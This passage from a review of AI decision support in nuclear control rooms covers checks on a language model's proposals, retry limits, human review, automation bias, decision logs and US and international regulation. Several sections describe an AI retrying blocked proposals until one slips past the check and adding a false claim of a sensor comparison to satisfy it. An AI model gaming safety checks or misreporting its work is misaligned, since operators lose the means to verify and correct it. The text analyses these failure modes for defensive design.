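Most designs give the AI the reason for the refusal and let it try again. Sankar and colleagues compared this with telling the AI only that its request had not gone through. With only that message, one small model made 271 blocked requests for 141 different actions, often repeating itself. When it was told which rule it had broken and given a hint, it made 144 blocked requests for 104 actions. Across five models, the share of refused actions that the AI later carried out properly rose from 5.5% to 9.1% with the fuller message. Vyas and colleagues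 say the most useful reasons name the limit, the equipment and the size of the breach, such as "predicted level 22%, minimum 23%".

The software could also suggest a permitted alternative. Sankar and colleagues' program found one for 88 of 252 requests refused because of a wrong value, usually in a few thousandths of a second. They tested this on recorded requests and did not send the suggestions to the AI. In a plant, the nearest permitted value may be right at a limit or may no longer do what the operator wants, so a suggestion needs to go through the whole check again.

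Retrying is dangerous when the plant is changing quickly. If each attempt takes 40 seconds, four attempts take 160 seconds, and the level in the running example falls by

(160 ÷ 60) × 2 ≈ 5.3 points.

A quick power cut that was acceptable at 28% might cause a trip if the AI does not propose it until 22.7%. *OperAItor* allows up to four proposals, but its tests do not include the effect of this delay because the simulated plant is paused while the AI and the check work.

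Repeated attempts also give the AI more chances to find a gap in the check. Suppose that the check wrongly accepts 5% of harmful proposals. If the AI makes four different harmful proposals and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%.

Detailed reasons for a refusal can make this worse. If the software reports that the AI's record lacks a sensor comparison, the AI may simply add a sentence claiming it made one. The software should therefore look for the comparison in its own records.

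A limit on attempts reduces both dangers. Vyas and colleagues suggest counting repeated failures of the same kind instead of all attempts, because an AI that has twice exceeded the same limit is probably not making progress. The time available matters too. At 34%, the plant is seven minutes from a trip. If an operator needs four minutes to understand the situation and an action takes one minute to work, the AI has

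7 − 4 − 1 = 2 minutes

for all its attempts. That allows three at 40 seconds each. At 30%, there would be no time for even one.

When the attempts run out, some versions of *OperAItor* send no new command, and the ordinary controllers and the protection system keep working. This is reasonable if the plant is steady, but it does not "hold the plant as it is" when the level is falling. It can also be dangerous halfway through a sequence. If the AI has closed one feedwater path and the check then rejects the command to open the other, sending no command leaves the steam generator without water. The software should check such actions together or require a safe stopping point between them.

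A less strict version of *OperAItor* may carry out the best proposal even if none is predicted to restore normal operation, provided its predicted outcome is better than that of doing nothing. This helps when there are no good options, but the plant then depends heavily on the prediction being right.

When the AI cannot solve a problem, handing the decision to the operator is usually better. In four of *OperAItor*'s cases, no single permitted action would have kept the plant within its limits, so passing the problem on was the right response. The danger is that the AI hands over too late, or to someone who may not have been following events, such as a remote supervisor.

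Vyas and colleagues instead pass control to a fallback that engineers designed in advance. For a reactor, this might be an automatic trip. A trip is a good choice when time is short and shutdown is safe, but not when all three auxiliary feedwater trains are out of service, so the fallback needs its own conditions.

### When the check itself fails

If the check crashes, it can either let proposals through or block them. Reddy and colleagues' software lets them through, to avoid blocking useful actions because of a programming error. Sankar and colleagues' software blocks a proposal if any information it needs is missing or malformed. The drawback is that 72 of the 1,702 requests it stopped were blocked because of faults in the software that connected it to the test.

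Blocking is the better default for an AI's proposals, since the crew can still act without the AI. A check on an operator's own actions is usually safer if it gives a warning but lets the action through. A software crash should never prevent an operator from tripping the reactor.

Stale data are harder to notice than a crash. If a reading is two minutes old, the software uses a level of 27% when the true level is 23%, and it may accept a power reduction that causes a trip. Engineers can calculate the maximum allowable age of a reading from how fast the quantity changes. With a 1-point margin for delay, the limit here is 30 seconds. A timestamp will not reveal a frozen sensor that keeps sending the same value with a new time, so the software also has to compare sensors.

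An approval can also become outdated. *ZeroGate* (2026) allows software to rely on an earlier approval only if the action and the relevant facts have not changed. Sankar and colleagues similarly tie a user's approval to one exact action and one state of the database, and allow it to be used only once. Applying this rule literally in a plant would cancel every approval within a second, because some reading is always changing. A more practical approval might last for 60 seconds, as long as the level stays above 33% and no new alarm appears.

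The software may also have the wrong revision of the procedure. If only the check is out of date, it will probably refuse proposals that the crew can see are correct, and someone will investigate. If the AI and the check both use the old revision, the check will accept the AI's outdated proposals and the error will be much less obvious. Mermer and colleagues plan to give each document a version and a period of validity, and to retire or mark old procedures. A check could also be made to run only when its revision matches the one the crew has open. Vyas and colleagues recommend replaying recorded faults whenever the AI model changes, and the same test would make sense whenever the rules change.

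A rule can also be wrong from the beginning. When Reddy and colleagues examined their four checks, one had been right all 161 times it refused a request, while another had been right in only 5% of its refusals. Plants should therefore review refusals as well as accidents. Reviewing refusals cannot reveal wrongful acceptances, so someone also has to examine accepted proposals or deliberately submit bad ones.

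Errors that the AI and the check share are the hardest to find. One version of *OperAItor* uses a second call to the same language model to judge the first one's proposals, so both may misunderstand a fault in the same way. A check written as separate code can have a milder form of this problem. For example, Sankar and colleagues used a language model to draft their rules before people corrected them. If one model both drafts a plant's rules and proposes its actions, it may misread the same sentence of a procedure twice. The plant can reduce this risk by having people write the rules from the original procedure and by giving the check at least one measurement that the AI does not use.

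## What does a human reviewer need in order to catch a wrong proposal?

If an AI model and the check on its proposals misread a procedure in the same way, the operator may be the last safeguard before the interlocks and the protection system. But a message such as "Open feedwater valve to 70%: passed all tests" gives the operator almost nothing to review. The information the operator needs depends on when the review takes place.

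### Before, during and after an action

An operator who approves an action beforehand has to decide whether it is right for the plant at that moment. In the running example, the AI might propose opening the feedwater valve from 50% to 70% when the steam generator level is 34%. The operator needs to see the exact change, the procedure step that calls for it, the readings behind it, and the forecast level with and without the change. At least one reading should come from an instrument that the AI did not use, or the operator may repeat the AI's mistake. The operator also needs to know how much time is left to decide.

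Once the valve starts to move, the operator has to notice whether the plant is responding as expected. A display could show the predicted level beside the actual one and mark the point where the operator should step in. It should also show whether the AI, the ordinary controller or a person is controlling the valve, and how to take over.

Investigators who reconstruct the event later need a record of every proposal, including the refused ones, and of what the operator's screen showed at the time. Without that record, they can mistake a warning that was three screens away for one the operator ignored.

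A plant needs all three kinds of review. A reviewer who only approves actions beforehand cannot catch a valve that sticks afterwards, and one who only supervises is too late to stop an action that nobody can quickly undo, such as tripping the reactor.

### Advice that leaves the decision to the operator

Idaho National Laboratory's computerized operator support system (COSS) is one of the few designs of this kind that licensed crews have tried. In *Operator-in-the-Loop Study for a Computerized Operator Support System (COSS)*, Ulrich, Lew and colleagues (2017) describe software that detects faults, diagnoses them, predicts how the plant will behave and recommends a response. PROAID, a program from Argonne National Laboratory, diagnoses the fault using conservation equations and the plant's sensor readings. Rules then match the fault to a procedure. The operator decides whether to accept the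 diagnosis and follow the procedure.

Ulrich and colleagues say that such a system's reasoning must be transparent and familiar to operators, and that the system must work slowly enough for them to interact with it. An automatic controller does not have to meet either condition.

In August 2016, two crews of three licensed operators tried COSS in a full-scale simulator set up like their own control room. They dealt with a failed temperature controller in the system that cleans the reactor coolant and adjusts its volume. Each crew used three versions of the control board: the existing analogue one, a digital one, and one with COSS. After each run, an independent specialist led a discussion using the same set of questions. A year later, a third crew from the same plant tried an expanded version of COSS and thought aloud while using its new part for the turbine.

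The results are mostly opinions. Ulrich and colleagues explain that licensed operators are scarce and expensive, so the sample was small and performance measurements from it would have had limited validity. In addition, the temperature controller failed slightly differently in the COSS runs, although the consequences for the plant were the same. *Nuclear reactor crew evaluation of a computerized operator support system HMI* (2017), a conference paper on the first two crews, likewise summarises its findings as lessons for design.

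When a small leak started in the line that draws off coolant for cleaning, the PROAID software detected a fault within 18 seconds. The plant's ordinary alarms would not have sounded for 26 minutes. However, PROAID could not tell whether the line was leaking or blocked, or exactly where the fault was.

The crew found the early warning useful but criticised how COSS presented it. The display highlighted the components that might be faulty, which the operators thought could draw their attention to the wrong information. They wanted it to direct them to the key evidence, the reduced flow in the line. In another scenario, a seal on a reactor coolant pump leaked too little to set off an alarm. COSS highlighted the seal, and the operators confirmed the leak within two minutes by examining the pump's pressures. A good review works roughly this way, with the software showing people where to look and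 people using other readings to check whether it is right.

The operators also liked seeing live values and recent trends inside each procedure step, and wanted to look ahead in the procedure. They asked for a list of earlier faults, which could help them judge whether a new one was real. But they did not want everything on the screen at once, and warned that too many trend graphs could lead to "death by information". They also did not want the software to act without their permission.

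When the turbine version of the software flags a sensor reading as wrong, it replaces the reading with its own estimate and displays a message about the change. If the sensor was right, this removes the evidence of the software's mistake. Showing both values would be safer.

Ulrich and colleagues describe no scenario in which a crew was deliberately given a wrong diagnosis. The trials are therefore good evidence of what operators want from an adviser, but they cannot show how often operators would catch its errors.

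### Warnings only when harm is expected

The concealed intelligent assistant (CIA) reverses the roles, with software reviewing what people do. It runs in the background while the operator works and warns only if it predicts that a mistake will harm the plant.

Ahn and Lee (2018), in *An Unsafe Acts Autodetection Process in Nuclear Power Plant Operations*, divide the review into two stages. The software first compares the operator's action with the procedure, which it stores as a coloured Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from place to place as conditions are met. They sort the instructions in a procedure into four types:

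- a jump to another step;
- an action with no condition attached;
- an action that depends on a simple comparison, such as whether the steam generator level is at least 6%;
- an action that depends on a more complex judgement, such as whether reactor pressure is stable enough to reduce the emergency injection of water.

Fixed rules can handle the simple comparisons. For complex judgements, Ahn and Lee suggest analysing how readings change over time, or machine learning.

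If the action departs from the procedure, or the operator omits a required step, the software predicts the effect on the plant's critical safety functions. It warns the operator only if one of these functions would be impaired. The warning includes the reason and a way to correct the mistake, and the operator makes the final decision.

The prediction stage is there because experienced operators sometimes depart from a procedure on purpose, and this can make the plant safer. Ahn and Lee worry that warnings about such actions would badly damage trust in the system. An invented example shows the size of the problem. Out of 1,000 actions, 50 depart from the procedure and five of those would do harm. A system that checked only the procedure would give 50 warnings, of which 45 would be unnecessary. If the prediction stage catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless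 ones, the number of warnings falls to

5 × 0.9 + 45 × 0.1 = 9,

and half of them are justified. The price is that the system misses one harmful action in ten.

In *Operation validation system to prevent human errors in nuclear power plants*, Ahn, Bae and colleagues (2022) describe a later version that uses neural networks for both stages, one to predict the results of operators' decision-making and the other to predict plant readings. They argue that a system that alerts operators only when it predicts harm adds as little as possible to their mental workload. *Deep Learning Model for Predicting Future Trends of NPP Parameters* (Jung, Bae and Lee, 2024), a later paper on the forecasts by members of the same group, combines a model of how an accident develops with one that evaluates the impact of operators' actions.

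Silence, though, may mean that the action is safe, that the forecast is wrong or that the software has crashed. A small indicator showing that the system is running and when it last completed a check would at least rule out a crash.

The same rule would be too lenient for reviewing an AI's proposals. An operator who departs from a procedure usually has a reason and can explain it to a colleague. When an AI proposes a departure and the forecast shows no harm, the forecast may be missing something the procedure accounts for. The operator should therefore see every departure the AI proposes, even if it is forecast to be harmless.

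### Approval when human error is likely

*NuHF Claw* uses estimates of human error to decide when its AI needs a person's approval. It uses a simulated operator to predict how long a task will take, then calculates the chance that the real operator will run out of time. A language model helps estimate the chance that the operator will misunderstand the situation or make the wrong decision. A Bayesian network, a model for combining uncertain quantities, turns these estimates into a single risk for the proposed action.

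If the risk is low, the software may help the operator find the right screen. If the risk is above a threshold, the software can only suggest an action and explain the risk, and an operator has to approve the action before it goes ahead.

When the risk is high because the operator is overloaded, this design asks for approval from the person the software has just rated as likely to make a mistake. For a reactor shutdown, the prototype gave one operator a score of 100 for mental workload, time pressure and effort, while two colleagues scored only 20 for time pressure. One of those colleagues might be a better reviewer, provided that they had been following events.

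The evidence for *NuHF Claw* is hard to assess because the paper is inconsistent about the number of participants. It reports in one place that three graduate students took part, but in another it compares the model's predictions with data from six participants. Six seems more likely, because the paper also reports about three hours of data from sessions of 20 to 40 minutes per person, and three people could have produced at most two hours.

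More importantly, the developers report no result for the approval gate, so their experiment does not show whether the gate works. They say the experiment demonstrates that the system can restrict unsafe recommendations, but they give no threshold and no count of approvals or refusals. Their results cover only the diagnosis of a fault, the mapping of procedures to screens, and estimates of workload and task time.

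### Ten minutes for a decision

In the running example, the crew has ten minutes between the alarm and the automatic trip. Suppose that the AI takes one minute to make a proposal, the operator needs four to review it, and the plant takes two to respond. The total is

1 + 4 + 2 = 7 minutes,

which leaves three to spare. If the operator first refuses two other proposals, and each takes two minutes from start to refusal, the total becomes

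2 × 2 + 7 = 11 minutes.

The reactor trips a minute before the third proposal, which may be a perfectly good one, can take effect.

Review times vary. *NuHF Claw*, following NRC guidance, assumes that control-room action times are lognormally distributed with a spread of 0.28. If reviews follow the same pattern and have a median of four minutes, about two-thirds take between three minutes and five minutes 20 seconds. The chance of overrunning then rises steeply with each refusal.

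| Proposals refused first | Typical total | Time available for the last review | Chance that the review takes too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 minutes | 7 minutes | 2% |
| One | 9 minutes | 5 minutes | 21% |
| Two | 11 minutes | 3 minutes | 85% |

The budget also sets two deadlines for the crew. A proposal has to appear within four minutes of the alarm, before the level falls below 32%, to leave time for a normal review. The operator has to decide within eight minutes of the alarm, before the level falls below 24%. A display should show these deadlines, because an operator absorbed in a review can easily lose track of time. The crew needs to know beforehand what it will do if the second deadline passes without a decision.

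Extra safety features can use up the time an operator needs to review a proposal. The language model in *NuHF Claw* takes up to 150 seconds to estimate the risk of human error. If the operator had to wait for this estimate before seeing the proposal, a single proposal would take 9.5 minutes.

Detecting the fault earlier is probably the best way to gain time. If diagnostic software warned the crew at 46% instead of 40%, they would have another three minutes, enough to fit the eleven-minute sequence. The operator can also start examining the readings while the AI prepares its proposal. Just telling operators to review faster would be a mistake, because they would probably skip the independent readings.

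### What a decision log can establish

Investigators need a record that separates the AI's mistakes from faults in the check, the procedure graph and the plant's equipment. Park and colleagues designed a decision log for this purpose, with one entry per proposal, and tested it with their feedwater prototype.

| What the log records | What a reviewer can establish |
|---|---|
| Time in the scenario and procedure step | When the AI made the proposal, and at what point in the procedure |
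| Action, target and value | Exactly what it asked for |
| Current step and the actions that the graph allowed there | Whether the action belonged to the step, and what else the AI could have chosen |
| Whether the check accepted the proposal, its result and the reason for any refusal | Whether the action went ahead, and which rule stopped it if not |
| Plant state before and, for accepted actions, after | What the readings were at the time, and what changed |
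| The AI's explanation | What reason it gave |

The list of allowed actions is especially useful because the reviewer can use it to tell whether the AI or the procedure graph was at fault. Suppose the crew should have started a standby pump but the AI proposed opening the valve further. If starting the pump was on the list, the AI made a poor choice, but if it was missing, the error is in the procedure graph and replacing the AI model would not fix it.

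Reviewers can also learn from refused proposals. If the AI makes the same request at step 2.3 in ten different runs and is refused each time, either the model keeps misreading the step or the graph is missing a link. Park and colleagues also want to use the log to compare AI with human operators, by finding where they take different paths through a procedure to the same result.

The log would need more fields in a working plant. The prototype ran without an operator, so there was no approval to record. An investigator would want to know who reviewed the proposal, what the screen showed, how long the review took and why the operator agreed or refused. The log should also include the forecast that the check relied on and the versions of the AI model, the procedure and the rules, because all three change.

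One reading after the action is not enough either. The prototype's log entry for an accepted valve adjustment shows that the valve moved to its new position, but not whether the steam generator level recovered, which takes two minutes in the running example. Further readings after one, two and five minutes would help show whether the action worked.

Park and colleagues have not tested the log with human reviewers. A reasonable test would be to give investigators several recorded runs with known errors and measure how many they find with and without the log.

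### Why the AI's explanation counts for less

A language model that proposes opening the valve can also produce a fluent reason for doing so. Park and colleagues treat this explanation as auxiliary because nothing guarantees that it accurately describes how the model chose the action. The explanation is another output of the same model, and it can be correct about the plant but leave out what led to the choice.

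Reviewers can instead rely on records made by software outside the model, which can show the step, the verdict and the change in the plant's state. If the AI explains that it opened the valve because the standby pump was unavailable, a reviewer can look up the pump's state at that moment. If the pump was available, the reviewer has found an error. If it was unavailable, the stated fact is true, but the reviewer still does not know whether that was why the model opened the valve.

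The model's explanation matters less for judging whether the valve adjustment was right than for predicting what the model will do next time. Whether the adjustment suited the step and the plant does not depend on what produced it. Engineers should be cautious about relying on the explanation for such predictions.

The recorded evidence can also mislead, because a good result after an action does not prove that the action caused it. After the valve opens, for example, the level might recover because a field worker has just restarted a pump. The log therefore has to include what people and other automatic systems did at the same time.

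Explanations may not help people much even at the moment of decision. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes a randomised study in which clinicians from 13 American states diagnosed patients from written cases. Their accuracy was 11.3 percentage points lower with help from a systematically biased AI than without AI. When the biased AI also gave explanations, their accuracy was 9.1 points lower than without AI, and the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant.

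### When people stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output instead of looking for other evidence. It can lead people to miss a problem because the software gave no warning, or to follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. Most of the controlled research that Stein reviews comes from medicine.

| Task | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing hospital patients | The randomised study with written cases | Accurate AI raised accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 points; biased AI lowered it by 11.3 |
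| Assessing chest pain | Randomised trial of help from GPT-4 | Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for one patient group and from 63% to 80% for another |
| Reading heart traces | Trainee doctors used a system with deliberately wrong output | Accuracy fell from 57% to 48% |
| Clinical questions of several kinds | Controlled studies comparing answers before and after computer advice | Clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one in 6–11% of cases |

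The chest pain trial is from 2025, but the study of heart traces is from 2003, long before language models. None of these studies took place in a control room, where a crew works together with written procedures. The results still give good reason to doubt that professionals will reliably notice bad advice. Stein finds that experts are generally less vulnerable than novices, but not immune.

The figures from the first study allow a rough estimate of when an AI does more good than harm. With the larger benefit, the gains and losses balance when the AI gives good advice in a share *p* of cases such that

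4.4 × *p* = 11.3 × (1 − *p*), so *p* ≈ 0.72.

With the smaller benefit, *p* is about 0.80, and many AI systems do better than that. But this calculation treats all errors as equally serious, and in a plant one rare error could outweigh many small gains.

People are also poor at predicting their own behaviour. In flight simulator studies, pilots who had said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert did so when the alert appeared. In 2003, crews of the American Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft that the system had wrongly classified as threats, killing three people. A later analysis attributed the shootdowns to unwarranted trust in the system's classification and to training that put too little emphasis on verifying it independently.

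A highly reliable AI can make this worse. If it is right 95% of the time and an operator reviews ten proposals a year, the operator will see a wrong one about once every two years. By then, checking may feel like a formality. The operators who tried COSS similarly worried that the software would direct their attention well when its diagnosis was correct, but away from the real cause when the diagnosis was wrong.

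A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers have read the same AI recommendation, because their judgments are not independent and each may assume that the other has checked it. If their judgments were independent and each reviewer missed 10% of errors, only 1% would get past both. In experiments that Stein cites, teams did no better than individuals at responding to irregularities that the automation had failed to flag.

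There is less evidence on loss of skill. Stein argues that people who no longer do routine work themselves become less able to judge an AI's version of it, but gives no measurement of how quickly this happens. The example from aviation is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the crew did not perform the manual recovery that the situation required. Stein warns against attributing the accident to automation bias alone.

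The form of the AI support probably matters. Ahn and Lee argue that operators using CIA will depend on it less and keep their skills because they normally work without it. This is plausible, since the operators still practise the task every day, but Ahn and Lee have not tested it. Operators might also become less careful if they expect the software to catch their mistakes.

### Keeping reviewers able to disagree

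Stein recommends that a qualified reviewer form an opinion on conclusions that matter to safety before seeing the AI's output. The recommendation is for regulators who have months for a review, but a control room could use a quick version. During the minute the AI takes to produce a proposal, an operator or the shift technical advisor could say what they would do. If they say "start the standby pump" and the AI proposes closing a valve, the crew has an immediate reason to look more closely.

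Stein also recommends showing how close a result is to a limit, the AI's uncertainty and its assumptions as prominently as the conclusion. For the feedwater valve, "predicted minimum level 24%, possible error 3 points, trip at 20%" is much more useful than "safe". Each finding should link to its evidence so the operator can open the relevant reading or step without searching.

People should regularly do some of the work without AI so that they keep their skills. Their training should also include AI failures. According to Stein, aviation research shows that experiencing deliberate failures reduces over-reliance more than being told that failures are possible, but does not eliminate it. Nuclear crews already train in simulators, where an instructor can safely make the AI recommend the wrong valve.

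Such tests also measure how well people are reviewing. If a crew catches 18 of 20 planted errors, its measured success rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%, so a plant would have to combine results from many crews. It could also track how often operators reject the AI's proposals. A falling rejection rate might mean either that the AI has improved or that people have stopped checking, and planted errors can show which.

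One named person should be responsible for each approval, which fits licensed operators' existing legal responsibility. In the experiments that Stein reviews, people made fewer errors when they felt personally accountable, but merely requiring them to follow a procedure did not give the same protection. Managers also have to accept that an operator will sometimes reject a correct proposal. If the reactor then trips and the operator is reprimanded, the rest of the crew would learn to approve the next proposal.

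A useful aid can be as simple as a paper card. In the experiment with *NuHF Claw*, the students carried a card and circled each action on it before doing it, then marked it with an X afterwards. The developers credit the card with eliminating skipped steps, though they had no comparison group without it. A plant could try the same method for AI proposals at almost no cost, with the operator circling the one reading that would show the proposal to be wrong.

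## What do regulators and standards require?

American law already restricts who may act on an AI's proposal, although most of the rules predate language models. The NRC looks at how a plant uses AI in work the agency already oversees and does not regulate AI as a technology, so the main requirements are the general ones on operators, procedures and changes to the plant.

Those rules bind every licensed plant. Guidance usually describes one acceptable way to comply, and a plant may justify another. A draft rule is not binding until the agency issues it in final form. Developers sometimes fail to distinguish the three. In the abstract of *GURU*, Grosvenor and colleagues claim that nuclear and other guidance "now requires" their kind of design, but they later acknowledge that their sources include a draft rule, concept papers and a policy memorandum, and are not one certification regime.

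### American rules that already apply

Section 50.54 of the NRC's regulations allows only licensed operators and supervised trainees to operate a reactor's controls. "Controls" means equipment that directly affects reactivity or power, such as the control rod drives. Other people may operate equipment that affects power less directly only with the knowledge and consent of the licensed operator at the controls.

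A feedwater valve probably belongs in the second group, because extra feedwater cools the reactor coolant, which indirectly raises power. An operator who approves "open the valve from 50% to 70%" has clearly consented to that movement, but it is much less clear that switching the AI on at the start of a shift counts as consent to every later movement. This is less of a problem with conventional controllers, because the NRC can review their fixed responses as part of the plant's design.

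The duty to have procedures and follow them has two main sources. A plant's technical specifications require it to establish, implement and maintain written procedures for a long list of activities, including its response to abnormal events and emergencies. Appendix B to Part 50 adds 18 quality-assurance criteria for work that affects safety-related equipment. Under the fifth, people must do such work according to documented instructions, procedures or drawings. An AI's recommendation is none of these, so it gives a crew no grounds for skipping a step. (A senior operator can approve some departures in an emergency.)

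Appendix B also requires someone other than the original designer to verify a safety-related design, and it requires the plant to control revisions to the design documents. If a check on an AI's proposals counted as safety-related, someone other than the engineer who encoded a procedure step would have to verify the encoding. Otherwise, Appendix B would not require this, although it would still be good practice.

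Section 50.59 determines when a plant needs the NRC's approval before it changes equipment or procedures described in its safety analysis report. It needs approval if the change requires new technical specifications or meets any of eight criteria:

- an accident already analysed becomes more than minimally more frequent;
- a malfunction of equipment important to safety becomes more than minimally more likely;
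- the consequences of an analysed accident become more than minimally worse;
- the consequences of such a malfunction become more than minimally worse;
- a new type of accident becomes possible;
- a malfunction with a different result becomes possible;
- the plant exceeds or alters a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material;
- the plant departs from the method of evaluation behind its safety analysis.

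Suppose a plant has four steam generators and its safety analysis covers one feedwater valve failing open. If an AI can command all four valves, a single error could open them together and cool the reactor faster than the analysis covers. This malfunction would have a different result from those already analysed, so the plant would need a licence amendment before connecting the AI. A hardware limit of one valve at a time might avoid the problem.

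Document search would normally meet none of the criteria. Software that recommends actions is harder to classify. It doesn't operate valves, but the safety analysis may assume that the crew completes an action within a certain time, and distracting advice could make this less likely. Engineers should therefore assess how the software affects the crew as well as which equipment it can access.

### Where the NRC found gaps

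In June 2023 the NRC began reviewing whether its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides could accommodate AI. According to the NRC, the resulting report, published in October 2024, found the framework "generally sufficient", though some areas might need clarification. In Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), Matt Dennis, a senior data scientist at the agency, said the regulations were "fairly flexible enough".

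According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the reviewers at the Southwest Research Institute considered whether a plant could use AI within each guide's scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow this, and whether it gave adequate help in evaluating the AI. They found potential gaps in 71 guides and sorted them into eight categories.

The category most relevant to operators is implied manual actions, which covers guides that assume a person performs a task that software could now do. Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting, the category with the most guides, raises the same issue. In the training and human factors category, the reviewers could not say whether operators should still train on functions that AI performs, or whether an AI system needs a switch for handing control back to operators. The remaining categories are initial testing, special computations,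 safety-related software, radiation safety, and breathable air in control rooms, which might be unnecessary if nobody worked there.

Most of the regulations require that an action be completed but do not specify that a person must do it. They also let plants choose most calculation methods. Exceptions include models of emergency core cooling and of fracture toughness (steel's resistance to cracking), which must be based on physics. Grosvenor and colleagues write that, according to the assessment, models in safety-significant roles are generally expected to be physics-based. Nuclear Engineering International's account supports this only for these two kinds of model.

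The larger gap is that a guide may allow AI without explaining how a reviewer should judge it. The institute recommended new guidance on data quality, testing for rare events, fail-safe design, and how to test and document predictions. A fail-safe system would have to recognise inputs very different from its training data, flag anomalous outputs and keep errors from spreading.

NRC staff then considered nine ways to respond. Their preferred options included interim guidance, a desk guide for staff and a single regulatory guide for all uses of AI (Dennis, 2025, *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*). They ranked new rules among the least desirable options, along with doing nothing and relying on existing AI standards. Dennis acknowledges that without guidance, applicants and reviewers both struggle to judge whether an application is complete. For now, a plant that wanted to use AI in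 a safety role would have to work out much of the standard of proof with the NRC case by case.

That has mattered little so far, because plants have kept AI away from such roles. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2023) found that all use of AI at nuclear plants was then focused on applications that were not safety-related. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) studied how AI might meet the existing safety requirements for digital control systems, and one of its two test cases used computer vision to read gauges. Gauge reading is a sensible place to begin because an engineer can check the software's reading against the gauge, which is easier than verifying a recommendation about a feedwater fault.

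The NRC held another public workshop in September 2026, partly on progress with these regulatory questions. It also says on its web page *Artificial Intelligence* that it is replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", following an executive order of September 29. Both terms refer to the same technologies, so the new name does not by itself change what a plant must do.

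### New rules for small and advanced reactors

In May 2026 the NRC published a draft rule, Part 57, for microreactors and other reactors with comparable risks. NRC's *Proposed Part 57* lists remote and autonomous operation among the features that applicants may include. Autonomous operation does not have to involve AI, since a conventional controller with fixed logic could also run a reactor without a crew on site.

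The NRC (2026) is willing to consider remote or autonomous operation because the reactor's safety would depend mainly on its physical design, and much less on whoever or whatever controls it. The reactor's power would have to fall naturally as its temperature rises, and highly reliable passive means would have to remove heat after shutdown. Applicants would have to describe the design features behind any remote or autonomous operation, and use analysis, tests, operating experience or some combination of these to show that the reactor has the required safety attributes. One test of the design against sabotage assumes that no operator action succeeds.

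Technical specifications would still apply, so an autonomous controller would have limits to respect. Other requirements would loosen, as applicants could choose a quality-assurance programme instead of following Appendix B and could make more changes without a licence amendment. The NRC justifies the first change by citing the shrinking number of qualified nuclear suppliers. This may be reasonable for pumps and valves that a supplier already makes to a good commercial standard, but the argument is weaker for AI, where reviewers of the agency's own guides found existing standards hard to apply.

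Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet of reactors under Part 57. This works well if problems arise one at a time, but a fault in software shared by ten reactors could send that operator ten requests for help at once. An applicant should have to show what would happen in that case. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* reports that the NRC specifically invited comments on remote and autonomous operation, due June 15.

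Part 53, a separate framework for advanced reactors, took effect on April 29 and provides for "generally licensed" operators (Nuclear Energy Institute, 2026). The rule itself grants this licence, so the NRC does not issue one to each person. Existing plants must still use individually licensed operators under section 50.54.

Those plants may see changes too. On July 1 the NRC published a much broader draft. *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes it as covering licensing, safety oversight and siting. Power Magazine lists design changes and quality assurance among the draft's subjects, for both existing and advanced reactors. A plant planning to install AI support over several years should therefore watch for changes to section 50.59 and Appendix B, but comply with the current versions until a final rule replaces them.

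### Guidance from other regulators

The American, Canadian and British nuclear regulators published a joint paper in September 2024, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It offers principles but imposes no duties. According to the news site MeriTalk, the principles include continuous monitoring, a modular approach, data integrity and clear documentation. The regulators call the pace of AI development "somewhat antithetical to the slow and methodical change process" of the nuclear industry. For example, if a vendor replaces its language model every few months and a plant needs a year to approve a change, the plant must either run an old model or approve each new one before it has finished reviewing it. Running the old model is usually better, provided the vendor agrees to keep supporting it.

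Sweden's radiation safety authority has moved more cautiously. It commissioned a literature review, *Application of artificial intelligence technologies and machine learning for nuclear power plants* (Håkansson and Blackett, 2025), which found little guidance on which method or data to use for a given application. Håkansson and Blackett recommend common guidelines and safety requirements, but their recommendations are their own views and do not bind Swedish plants. The authority decided that it needed no specific further action in the short term beyond following developments and spreading knowledge among its staff.

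IAEA safety guides are also recommendations, unless national law or a plant's licence adopts them. The agency's 2022 guide on operational limits and procedures is relevant whatever software a crew uses. Work on AI itself continues partly through a working group in an IAEA network for innovation at operating plants, according to Dennis.

An exercise by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency may be the most useful international work on this subject. American companies had already asked for something similar. Lamb's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* records their request for "sandboxes" in which industry and the NRC could together work through the use of AI in safety-related applications.

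In the agency's exercise, regulators, plant owners and technology specialists from several countries considered software that detects anomalies in live plant data. They wrote a mock case covering its safety, security, safeguards and environmental effects, and examined it over two workshops. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that the participants saw considerable value in the software but found it hard to justify technically. They suggested independent verification of data and tight boundaries to keep the AI within the conditions it was trained on.

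They also considered AI used to justify running a plant closer to its limits. This is quite different from a warning system, because the plant gives up some of its existing margin in return for more output. An invented example shows what is at stake. A plant's conventional method estimates how much heat the fuel is producing, with an error of up to 6%, so the plant runs at an estimated 94% of the limit. An AI model appears to be accurate to within 2%, and the owner uses it to justify running at 98%. If both estimates turn out to be 5% too low, the true values are

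94 × 1.05 = 98.7% and 98 × 1.05 = 102.9%.

The same error is harmless before the change and breaks the limit after it.

The participants concluded that explainability was not enough for high-stakes uses and emphasised diverse, redundant barriers. For example, a physics model or fixed rules could be used to corroborate the AI's results. This is good advice, but it may remove much of the benefit of using AI. If the conventional estimate can always override the AI's, and its allowance for error stays at 6%, the plant still has to run at 94%. To gain the extra output, the owner has to rely on the AI for part of the safety claim or improve the conventional method enough to justify the change without the AI.

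The exercise shows where experts from both sides of a licence application expected difficulties. It provides no evidence about how well the software works, because the case was fictional and nobody operated a plant. The experts recommended that a new group develop technical guidance, including on the boundaries within which AI may operate.

### Standards and laws outside nuclear power

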